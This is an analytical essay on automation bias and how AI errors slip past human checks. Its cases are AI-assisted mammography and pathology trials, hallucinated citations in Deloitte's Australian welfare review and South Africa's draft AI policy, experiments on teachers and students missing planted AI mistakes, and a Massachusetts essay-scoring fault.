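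*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the first of these results as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. The difference could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, and it passed that test narrowly, because the upper end of the range was 18%.

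AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been noticed within two years. Some of them may have become dangerous later, and finding them early could save lives. Others may never have caused trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Lund University says that most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, but that doesn't show how many would have become dangerous. Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

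Despite those doubts, MASAI is strong evidence that relying on AI doesn't have to make a chain of checks worse. The AI system replaced a second radiologist for many women, and the results did not get worse. Software that makes different mistakes from a radiologist's may be a better second check than another tired radiologist. Hospitals that have two nurses double-check a medicine together may gain less from the second person.

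We can't tell from the trial how often a radiologist overlooked a cancer because the AI had given the image a low score. Some of the 82 interval cancers may have been missed this way, and excellent averages for 53,000 women don't rule that out.

### Why better averages can hide stubborn errors

MASAI and the planted-error experiments are consistent once we account for how often the AI is wrong. In an invented example, radiologists rate 75% of mammograms correctly on their own. With AI, they rate 82% correctly when its suggestion is right and 45% when it is wrong, which is close to the results for experienced readers in Dratsch's study. The AI is wrong for 5% of images, and these are no harder for humans than the rest. The table shows how many wrong ratings to expect in 10,000 images, first with one reader and then with two who work separately but see the same AI suggestion.

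| Images | One reader wrong, no AI | One reader wrong, with AI | Both wrong, no AI | Both wrong, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 where the AI is right | 2,375 | 1,710 | 594 | 308 |
| 500 where the AI is wrong | 125 | 275 | 31 | 151 |
| All 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,985 | 625 | 459 |

AI reduces the total number of errors in both cases. With these numbers, it would have to be wrong on almost one image in five before a single reader did worse with it than without it. But when the AI is wrong, the chance that both readers are wrong rises from 6% to 30%, and the 500 images it gets wrong now account for a third of all the errors that get past two readers.

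They are also harder to find afterwards. When two readers disagree, somebody usually looks again. In these 151 cases both readers may well agree with the AI, so the next doctor sees three matching opinions and has no reason to suspect that the readers' opinions depend on the AI's.

A harm rate can therefore look tiny or worrying depending on what it is a share of. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and did worse as a result. That is 0.2% of all assisted observations, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The pathologists still did far better than the mammography readers, and the trial tested the AI's real mistakes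 instead of planted ones. However, the trial was reported in the paper that introduces the model, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

A hospital manager would rightly care about the 0.2%, but a pathologist deciding how closely to look at the next slide also needs the 10%, because it measures how well people catch the software's errors.

That rate may not stay the same. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in which AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer. In a different study, doctors who were used to working with AI had a detection rate of 22.4% when they went back to working without it, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. If the doctors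 had lost some of their skill, they would also be less able to spot the adenomas that the AI misses.

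## Invented references in government, consultancy and academic reports

A false reference is much easier to catch than the false diagnosis in London, which the nurse could discover only with the patient in front of her. A reference includes an author, a title, a year and usually a journal or publisher, so someone who doesn't understand the subject can normally find out whether the work exists by searching online for a minute.

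A reference list is a good test of whether anybody checked a document. If an invented book gets past an author, a manager, a client and an editor, probably none of them looked it up, and they are even less likely to have checked claims that would take an afternoon to verify. But a list of real works doesn't show that anyone read them, or that they support the claims they are cited for.

### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

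Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which a computer system automatically penalises people on benefits, for example by pausing their payments. In December 2024 it hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the system followed the law and the department's own policy. Deloitte delivered a statement of its findings in June 2025 and a final report dated 4 July.

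On 2 September, Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance and explained how the false references got in. Near the end of the work, its team pasted the source list and draft citations into generative AI tools and told the tools to "complete and format" them in a set style. Completing a citation, unlike formatting it, means supplying missing details, which invites hallucination. The team also used AI to shorten its summary of a court case. Everyone on the team had taken training that stressed comparing AI output with the source material. Deloitte wrote that its review had corrected some errors and missed others.

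DEWR also had a chance to catch the invented references. In emails that DEWR released under freedom of information law, an official proposed on 1 July that the department comment on Wednesday, Deloitte make corrections on Thursday and the final report arrive on Friday. She had evidently clicked through the footnotes, because she listed eleven with broken links, which she called "formatting issues". Her check could only test footnotes that had links, and the invented books and articles had none.

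Links in two footnotes of the published report included strings such as "digital.gov.au+10digital.gov", which look like leftovers from the source labels in a chatbot's answer. Someone who recognised them might have asked how Deloitte had compiled the reference list.

### How the false references came out

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of an article in the *Australian Financial Review*. On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of problems. It included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that also seemed not to exist, and an article by Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. People in a small field tend to know what their colleagues have written, so they can notice a strange title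 without searching for it.

That afternoon Deloitte drafted a press statement claiming that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that a few titles had not fully matched their sources. DEWR declined to approve it. That evening Deloitte sent a letter admitting errors, which it said were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and offered replacements.

| Reference in the report | Replacement that Deloitte offered |
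|---|---|
| A non-existent book by Crawford about the welfare agency Centrelink, in six footnotes with various page numbers | A chapter she co-wrote on laws and machines, without page numbers, for all six |
| A second non-existent book by Crawford | A collection she co-edited on executive power |
| A non-existent article by Adams on choice and responsibility in social security | Her article on the office of the Information Commissioner, plus an article on regulation by two other people |
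| A real article by Carney under a false title | The same article under its real title |

Only the correction to Carney's title looks like a minor fix. If Deloitte's team had relied on Crawford's chapter, it should have been able to say which pages supported each of the six claims. More probably, somebody looked for a real work to suit claims the report had already made. Rudge reached a similar conclusion when he saw the corrected version. Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* quotes him as saying that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source".

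On 27 August, five days after Deloitte gave an assurance that only the references were wrong, the journalist found an error in the body of the report. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" on who must prove a debt in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about welfare debts. The judge's name was Davies, and her order contained neither the quoted words nor the paragraph numbers that Deloitte gave. The citation led to an unrelated migration case.

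### What DEWR found when it checked the whole list

DEWR's staff also checked the references one by one and marked 46 of the roughly 140 entries in the final report as needing review. About half of the 46 were works or legal provisions that the staff could not find or thought did not exist, and most of the others had faults such as wrong dates and misspelled names. The report cited a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" three times. The staff found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, but no meeting of the named forum in the month of the supposed speech.

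This check also missed errors. Deloitte had given the same Ombudsman's report the wrong number in five footnotes. DEWR's staff were looking for this kind of mistake, but they flagged it in only three of the footnotes and marked the other two "accurate". The mistake was trivial and five footnotes are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that one pass through a long list can miss errors.

Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September and DEWR published it on 3 October, with more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes deleted, by RealKM's account. DEWR replaced that version with another corrected one on 3 February 2026, according to the page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

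### The refund, and who knew about the AI

DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but hadn't known about the citations. In its September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte claimed to have told DEWR the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, objected in a letter that DEWR has also released. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never told her department that AI had caused them. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and demanded the last instalment of the fee, $97,587.11.

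Deloitte refunded that sum, less than a quarter of the contract's value, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, an Australian Greens press release about a Senate hearing. An article about unchecked claims in official documents on the news site iAfrica puts the refund at $290,000. That figure is almost certainly a confusion with the value of the whole contract, which Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives as US$289,000.

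Deloitte added a passage about AI to the corrected report. In its covering letter, it described the passage as a record of the code analysis, which DEWR had approved, and mentioned no similar passage about the tools that had produced the false references. A reader who relied on the added passage could easily blame the wrong software.

In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Six weeks earlier, it had told the Department of Finance that its staff had reviewed the AI output. Perhaps somebody did review it, but less thoroughly than the firm's rules required. Deloitte did not explain in either letter who checked the references, which ones they checked, or what they checked them against.

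### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's draft national policy on AI had a much shorter reference list and went through more approvals. It followed a government summit in April 2024 and a draft framework that August, according to Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The acting head of the communications department praised the draft's "deeper focus on the ethical governance of AI systems" in his foreword, as quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fake citations* (2026). The Cabinet approved the draft at sittings on 25 March and 1 April 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment.

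At least six of the 67 sources in South Africa's draft national AI policy did not exist, according to a letter from Article One, a civil rights group. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reproduces the list. The entries look ordinary, with two or three authors each and exact page numbers. TechCentral says they were attributed to real journals and to authors who had never written on the topics. An attentive reader would have paused at one entry, which placed an article on legal frameworks in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*.

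The letter prompted the news outlet News24 to investigate. On 26 April, 16 days after publication, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy. In his statement, carried in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was "that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification" and promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance. The department later suspended two officials.

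Zawya's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* reports that Malatsi told a parliamentary committee in May that internal checks had not flagged the problem before News24 did. He also acknowledged that staff had not disclosed using AI to compile the references. Looking up all 67 sources would have added a little over an hour to a process that lasted two years. Nobody expects Cabinet ministers to do that themselves. They could reasonably assume that the department had done it, so their approval added no real check.

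### Did the references come from Chile?

At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, asked whether the suspended officials had translated a Spanish-language Chilean document that already contained fictitious references. The department's director-general replied that this was part of the investigation, according to Joburg ETC. If this is true, the invented sources passed from a Chilean document into a South African one, and the officials may have taken them for a foreign colleague's work.

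At least five of the six false titles mention South Africa, for example "AI Ethics in South Africa: Implications for Trust and Fairness in AI". A Chilean author would have little reason to cite them, real or invented, so a simple version of this story is hard to believe. Officials might have used an AI tool to translate the text and adapt it to South Africa, and the tool might have adapted the references too. That is speculation, but it would explain both the Chilean origin and the South African titles. In that case the original references could have been genuine.

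### How a false reference comes to look real

Crawford's non-existent book on Centrelink spread from one Deloitte document to another. The *Statement of Assurance* (2025) cited it once in June, and the final report cited it six times in July. Several of the seven citations referred to particular pages, and someone who read both documents might have taken the book for a standard work on the subject.

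Academic search engines can help invented references spread, because some create an entry for any work that appears in a reference list, even if they have never found the work itself. Suppose a student sees the Centrelink book in Deloitte's report and cites it in a thesis without looking for a copy. A search engine indexes the thesis and lists the book as cited once. The next writer does the one-minute check of searching for the title, finds the entry and wrongly concludes that the book exists. She cites it in her own paper, which raises the count to two. To avoid the mistake, she would have to look for the book itself, for instance in the publisher's catalogue. An AI system that searches the web can also cite the book without looking for a copy, so the reference can spread further without misleading another person first.

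People also let false references persist by treating them as formatting problems. In May 2025 the Trump administration published a report on children's health that cited non-existent studies. According to iAfrica, *The Washington Post* found the string "oaicite", often a sign of ChatGPT, attached to some of the web addresses. The White House press secretary called the errors "formatting issues", much as the DEWR official had described her broken links, and a revised version appeared within hours. Tidying a citation is enough to fix its formatting, but if the source is false, someone also has to check what the claim beside it was based on.

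### How many references are false?

Three official documents have counts that allow a rough comparison. The third is a threat report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which admitted that two of its 2025 reports contained sources hallucinated by AI. Researchers at a German university found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were incorrect, according to iAfrica. The last column shows the chance that a reviewer would have found a problem by looking up ten entries at random.

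| Document | Entries | False, incorrect or impossible to find | Chance of finding one in ten random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's final report | about 140 | about 23 | 84% |
| South Africa's draft policy | 67 | at least 6 | 64% |
| ENISA's threat report | 492 | 26 | 42% |

Ten minutes of checking would probably have exposed the first two documents, and one bad entry should have prompted somebody to check the rest. The shares, from 5% to 16%, are a poor guide to official reports in general, because these documents became known for being bad and the people who counted used different standards. DEWR's staff counted a work as missing if they couldn't find it, and in one footnote they counted the Amato case as missing even though they knew it existed.

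The same problem is worse in academic publishing, where there are too many references to check by hand and large counts have to rely on software. Suppose a program examines 100,000 references in accepted papers, of which 500 are invented. It flags 95% of the invented ones but also 1% of the real ones, perhaps because they are old, in another language or misspelled. It will flag 475 invented references and 995 real ones, so about two-thirds of the references it flags will be real. A company that sells such a program could report 1,470 fabricated references, almost three times the true number, without lying about what its software found.

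Such a count is therefore of little use unless people have looked up a random sample of the flagged references, and a sample of the unflagged ones to see what the program missed. Real references with misspelled titles also need a separate category from invented ones. A librarian could have found Carney's article despite the error, but Crawford's book on Centrelink did not exist.

### Whether the conclusions survive

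A false reference doesn't make the sentence that cites it false. Deloitte relied on this point from the first day, and later stated that the corrections "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations. DEWR agreed that the recommendations had not changed.

For much of the review this is believable. Deloitte's main job was to compare computer code with legislation and policy, and deleting a reference to a book by Crawford doesn't change what the code does. There was also separate evidence of problems with the framework. According to Austaxpolicy's *final report targeted compliance framework assurance review*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had found that agencies unlawfully cancelled people's payments under it.

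It is less convincing for the parts that used the academic literature. If Deloitte could remove a source without changing the recommendation, the source did not support it. Either Deloitte had other reasons, which it should have given, or the recommendation had less support than readers thought. For example, Deloitte cited Carney's article for a recommendation to build the system from separate modules. The journalist pointed out that Carney argues against excessively restrictive conditions on benefits, and Deloitte answered that modules would leave room for human judgement in complex cases. That may well be right, but even with the article's title corrected in the footnote, the argument is Deloitte's and not Carney's.

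The false quotation from Amato matters more, because it presented invented words as a judge's statement of the law in a report on whether a system was lawful. Deloitte rewrote the summary of the case. The principle in the invented quotation, that officials must have evidence for a debt, may still be sound, but readers could no longer cite the quotation as the court's authority for it.

The judgement that nothing important had changed also came from Deloitte. The firm described its second review as independent, but its own chief risk officer directed the review, and it had been defending the findings since 22 August. DEWR checked whether the references existed, but its list has no column for whether each source supported the claim, so Deloitte's statement about the findings seems to have gone largely untested.

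In South Africa, Malatsi told the committee that much of the policy's content had not faced significant challenge. Mondaq's *The Hallucinatory Irony Of It All*, a commentary by lawyers, predicts that the new draft will take much the same direction because the 2024 framework behind it still stands. A policy also consists largely of choices, such as whether to set up an ethics board, which an article can inform but not prove right. But a panel of seven experts is now reviewing the document and may recommend removing parts of it.

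In May the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that by September Malatsi was promising one by March. The six references will have delayed the policy by most of a year, though they may not have changed any of its proposals.

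## Experiments with teachers and students who were given AI mistakes

Checking the mark on a pupil's work takes more effort than looking up a reference in a catalogue, because the teacher has to mark the work again. If she leaves an AI system's wrong mark in place, that doesn't by itself show that she trusted the software, because she might have left a colleague's wrong mark too. Researchers can test this by showing teachers the same wrong mark and changing only whether they say it came from an AI system or a colleague.

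### The same wrong mark under two names

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw an exercise from their own subject with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and an existing score of 5 out of 10. A computer randomly chose whether the teacher was told that the score came from a colleague or an AI system, and whether four of the five answers were right or only one. The teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

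At two points per answer, the fair grade was 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the suggested 5 was three points too harsh or three points too lenient. A teacher could work this out by counting. The researchers measured how far each teacher ended up from the fair grade and called the distance the "grading fairness gap":

gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

For example, a teacher who sees four right answers and raises the 5 to a 6 has a gap of |6 − 8| = 2. Leaving the 5 alone gives a gap of 3, and correcting it to 8 gives a gap of 0. A teacher who overshoots and awards 10 also has a gap of 2.

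| Suggested score | Fair grade | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.4) |

When the score was too harsh, the gap was 1.39 points under a colleague's label and 0.302 points (22%) larger under the AI label. The gap would grow by the same amount if ten more teachers in every hundred left the 5 untouched instead of correcting it fully.

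When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the range is wide enough that the label could have had the same effect as in the harsh case. Goulas and colleagues also analysed all the teachers together and report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores. I trust this difference less than the result for harsh scores, because the two separate ranges overlap.

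### Why the averages differ by only 0.2

The two averages for the harsh score are 0.2 points apart, or 14%, but the published effect is 0.3. The larger figure comes from a regression that compares teachers of similar subjects in the same county and adjusts for factors such as age, experience and how generously each teacher had marked a sample exercise beforehand. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but in a single experiment one group can still have more of the teachers who tend to mark accurately.

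Suppose maths teachers have an average gap of 1 under a colleague's label, literature teachers have an average gap of 2, and the AI label adds 0.3 for both. By chance, 45% of the teachers who see the colleague's label teach maths, and 55% of those who see the AI label do. The averages are then 1.55 and 1.75, a difference of 0.2 rather than 0.3. A regression that compares teachers of the same subject recovers the 0.3.

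That example shows how such a difference can arise, but it doesn't show which characteristics caused it here. Adjusting only for subject and county gave an estimate of 0.264. The uncertainty range around the final estimate includes the raw difference of 0.2. As a percentage, the range runs from about 8% to 36%, so the 22% is only a rough estimate.

Before running the experiment in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) registered a short public plan, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. The plan named 600 participants and a slightly different outcome, how close each teacher's grade was to the first grader's. For any grade between 5 and 8, the two outcomes are equivalent, because a teacher who moves one point away from the 5 moves one point closer to the 8. But the plan doesn't mention harsh and lenient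 scores, so it gives less assurance that the contrast between them wasn't picked out afterwards.

### Most of the error survived under a colleague's name

The teachers did badly even without the AI label, which has attracted most of the attention. On average, they removed a little over half of the three-point error when they believed a colleague had given the harsh score, and about a third when they believed a colleague had given the lenient one. The average gap of 1.39 points that remained after the harsh score could mean that 46% of teachers left the 5 alone and the rest corrected it fully, or that nearly everyone settled on a 6 or a 7. In either case, a school that hid the AI label from its teachers would still have most of the problem.

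One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. But some of the gap may be unrelated to the suggested score, because teachers disagree about grades anyway. For example, a teacher who gives a 3 to a pupil with a single right answer may be rewarding effort. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed a group that marked the exercise without seeing any score. They planned such a group for their next trial, which Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* with a target of 1,500 teachers. The trial will also test whether a short explanation helps teachers tell good AI suggestions from bad ones.

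In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public recruited online made decisions about tutoring. People who saw a wrong AI suggestion were significantly more likely to choose wrongly than people who saw no suggestion. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. When the AI also gave its reasoning in text, tutors did not do significantly better than the public.

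### Why might teachers accept a harsh AI mark?

Asked afterwards how willing they would be to let AI grade, the Greek teachers averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. So a school can't assume that sceptical teachers will catch the software's mistakes.

To find out why the label mattered, the researchers asked each teacher after the grading to rate the first grader on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intentions and whether the reasoning made sense. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on the gap came through each opinion. The analysis multiplies the label's effect on the opinion by the link between the opinion and the gap. For instance, if the AI label raised the ability rating by one point, and each extra point went with a gap 0.1 larger, ability would account for 0.1 of the label's 0.3 effect.

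By this method, Goulas and colleagues attribute 73% of the effect under the harsh score to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The shares total more than 100%, apparently because the researchers analysed each opinion separately and the opinions overlap. Rigissa Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence".

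This is much weaker evidence than the comparison of labels. A computer assigned the labels at random, so the teachers who saw "AI" did not differ systematically from those who saw "colleague". But the teachers formed their own opinions of the grader. A teacher who has just left a 5 in place may call the grader competent to justify her decision, in which case the grade caused the opinion. A teacher in a hurry may leave the score unchanged and also rate the grader favorably. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

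The results are also hard to reconcile. The explanation works only if the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability, but the paper reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. Perhaps adjusting for subject, county and other characteristics reverses that difference. Otherwise, the multiplication gives a positive result only if teachers who thought less of the grader moved further from the fair grade, which is the opposite of the explanation. The experiment is good evidence that the label increased the gap under a harsh score, but the reason is still unclear.

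Which teachers deferred most is also uncertain. Under the harsh score, the AI label added 0.46 points for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with a postgraduate degree and 0.49 for those confident with technology. The effects were small and uncertain for teachers outside each of these groups. Monash presents this pattern as one of the study's most striking findings and quotes Megalokonomou calling it "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper is more cautious and notes that the uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap, so the difference between younger and older teachers, for example, could be due to chance.

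### One exercise and no pupil

Each teacher marked one exercise by a fictional pupil. The typical teacher finished the survey in about seven minutes, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Some teachers may have glanced at the 5, thought it looked reasonable and moved on. They could well take more care with a real pupil, who might fail the year or complain.

However, the list of right and wrong answers made this error far easier to find than most marking errors. A teacher marking essays has no such list and has to judge each one. She might rely more on the suggested mark, or she might ignore it and use her own judgement. The experiment can't show which, because it was designed to measure whether teachers would overrule a mark that was plainly wrong.

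Only the extra 0.3 points can count as automation bias, because the rest of the gap also appeared under a colleague's name. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra 0.3 points came from teachers who never read the list or from teachers who counted four right answers and still left the 5 unchanged.

The experiment also ended once the teacher had given a grade. No head of department reviewed the grade and no pupil saw it, so the experiment measures only one step in how an error spreads. Schools already score real essays with software, and the next person to see a wrong mark is often the pupil.

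Pupils can sometimes catch a wrong mark. A pupil who sees four ticks out of five beside a 5/10 can tell that the mark is too low, and has a good reason to object. But very few pupils will object to a 5 that should have been a 2, and that was the error the teachers corrected least. Pupils are in a worse position when the mistake is in the lesson rather than the mark.

### Students whose chatbot made planted mistakes

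In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether learners notice when a chatbot teaches them something false. The details here come from *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a release from Tiffany Li's university. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics it taught. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it.

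The learners could use an online textbook and a search engine, and they were offered a small cash bonus for reporting problems with a button under every chatbot answer. Even so, a learner had on average only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, at most half the 60% to 66% scored by a group whose chatbot made no errors.

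Some learners may have noticed an error without bothering to press the button, so the share who noticed could be higher than 15%. But if many had noticed silently, they would probably have answered more of the problems correctly. Li and colleagues also describe the setting as quasi-experimental, meaning that, unlike in the Greek experiment, participants were not fully randomly assigned. Some of the difference could therefore come from who was in each group, though that probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

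People with little experience of chatbots and people who were not native English speakers reported fewer errors, but when errors occurred, accuracy fell furthest among women and people who knew less about the subject. These groups are small subsets of the 177 participants, and the release doesn't explain why women were more affected. The result for prior knowledge is the easiest to understand, because someone who already knows what a median is can ignore a false definition of it.

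Li gives two reasons why so few learners checked. Some compared the chatbot's answer with what they already knew and looked the answer up only if the two conflicted. This is sensible for an expert, but a beginner who knows nothing about a topic will find no conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially on unfamiliar topics. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

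Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tried to make a chatbot less impressive by shortening its answers or having it always express uncertainty. With shorter answers, learners got better at spotting errors that involved faulty logic, but they did not consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. A warning on every answer doesn't help learners tell which answers are wrong, and learners who stop listening to the chatbot also miss its correct explanations.

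### When wrong feedback still taught something

Two experiments in mathematics suggest the opposite. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Three groups got AI feedback on twelve problems. The feedback was all accurate for the first group, half of it contained errors for the second, and all of it contained errors for the third. The fourth group got no feedback. Learners who got only faulty feedback learned significantly more than those who got none, as did learners who got only accurate feedback.

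The researchers suggest that learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. The group with only faulty feedback did spend more time on the problems and report more confusion than the group with none. But the researchers report no such gain for the group in which half the feedback was wrong. Perhaps that group had a harder task, because they could neither trust the feedback nor safely ignore it. If so, that is worrying, because feedback from a real tutoring system will be far more like the mixed feedback than feedback that is always wrong.

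*Math Education with Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, found a milder effect. People who saw AI explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the right answer.

Much of the disagreement with Li's study probably comes from the kind of mistake involved. An explanation of how to solve an equation can show the right method and still get 7 × 8 wrong, and a learner can check that by redoing the multiplication. Li's chatbot gave wrong facts about what the learner was trying to understand, and a learner can't check a false definition by recalculating.

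*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a similar difference between subjects. The AI systems it tested were nearly always right about Python programming but less accurate in game theory, where they produced plausible reasoning that led to wrong answers. One participant answered a game theory question correctly, then changed the answer after seeing the AI's wrong suggestion.

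### Why a student can't be the check on a teacher

Suppose a teacher asks an AI system for a handout on statistics, approves it without checking, and gives it to the class. The handout contains 1,000 statements, ten of which are wrong. A student who is new to the subject misunderstands one statement in five, so she will disagree with 198 of the 990 right statements and perhaps eight of the ten wrong ones. Each time she disagrees with the handout, there is a 96% chance that the mistake is hers. It would be reasonable for her to assume every time that she has misunderstood, but she would then miss every error.

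Better students disagree less often with correct statements, so their objections deserve more attention. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cites research by Prather and colleagues (2024) on beginners who learned programming with AI help. Stronger students could ignore poor suggestions, while those who were already struggling went further wrong. The students who most need correct explanations are thus the least able to notice when an explanation is wrong.

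Lack of knowledge also leads students to reject good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 quiz attempts by students who had consulted ChatGPT. In 46 of them, the student ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong, which was more common than following an incorrect suggestion. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of critical thinking. I doubt this, because a student who rejects a right answer for a wrong one has judged badly, even if independently. Students may also have followed fewer incorrect suggestions because ChatGPT gave few of them.

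Students who notice a tutor's mistake may still excuse it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes computer science students who worked with tutors they perceived as human or AI. The students reported ten mistakes, five by each kind of tutor, and usually explained them away. One student's AI tutor accepted an answer that said the opposite of the right one. The student realised this only after seeing model answers, and called the mistake "expected". Ten mistakes are too few to show whether students forgive AI more readily than people.

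Having a whole class check an AI's answers may help less than expected, because classmates tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. If each of thirty students had an independent 15% chance of reporting a mistake, at least one would report it 99% of the time. But if half of the mistakes are ones no beginner would notice, a class of any size will miss that half. And when students each ask a chatbot at home, a false answer may appear on only one screen, so no classmate can catch it.

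## Wrong essay scores and false accusations of cheating

A teacher who has read a pupil's work all year can often tell when an essay has the wrong score, whereas beginners struggle to notice a false statement in a handout. In the summer of 2025, a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed some scores that looked wrong, and the state eventually corrected the scores of about 1,400 essays.

### From the scoring program to a classroom in Lowell

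Massachusetts tests its pupils with a set of exams called MCAS, which includes essays in English. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page by the state's education department (DESE), describes how people and a computer program score the essays. Trained people first score thousands of essays by hand. The program learns from these to give similar scores to similar essays, and is tested on other hand-scored essays. If the program can't score an essay, a person does. In grades 3 to 8, people also score 10% of the essays as a check. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the program and one from a person.

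Most younger pupils therefore get a score that no human has looked at. The state sends preliminary results to school districts, which have a set period to report problems.

According to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the Lowell teacher told the school's principal and district leaders about the odd scores in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

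Once the state knew of the problem, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The problem affected roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts. Boston.com reports an average of one or two students per district, but these totals work out to nearly ten essays per district. Perhaps most districts had one or two and a few large ones had many.

The state says the problem was resolved in early August. It released the year's results publicly on 29 September (New England Public Media, *Mass. MCAS scores still not back to pre-pandemic levels*, 2025), so the correction came well before the scores were final.

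A shared program had put the same fault into 145 districts at once, much as one sports feed put the same errors into fifteen Gannett newspapers. But using the same program also made the fault easier to correct, because one report was enough to start a search for all the other cases.

### Why the human sample did not reveal the fault

A sample can miss a fault that affects few essays. If a fraction f of the essays is wrong and people read n of them at random, then

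chance of seeing no wrong essay = (1 − f)ⁿ

In Massachusetts, f was 1,400 out of 750,000, or about 0.19%.

| Essays read at random | Chance that none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 100 | 83% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 2,500 | 0.9% |
| 75,000 | practically zero |

A district official who read 100 essays would probably have found no wrongly scored essays. But the state's 10% sample comes to about 75,000 essays, and a random sample of that size should have contained about 140 wrongly scored ones, so the sample's size can't explain why the errors were missed.

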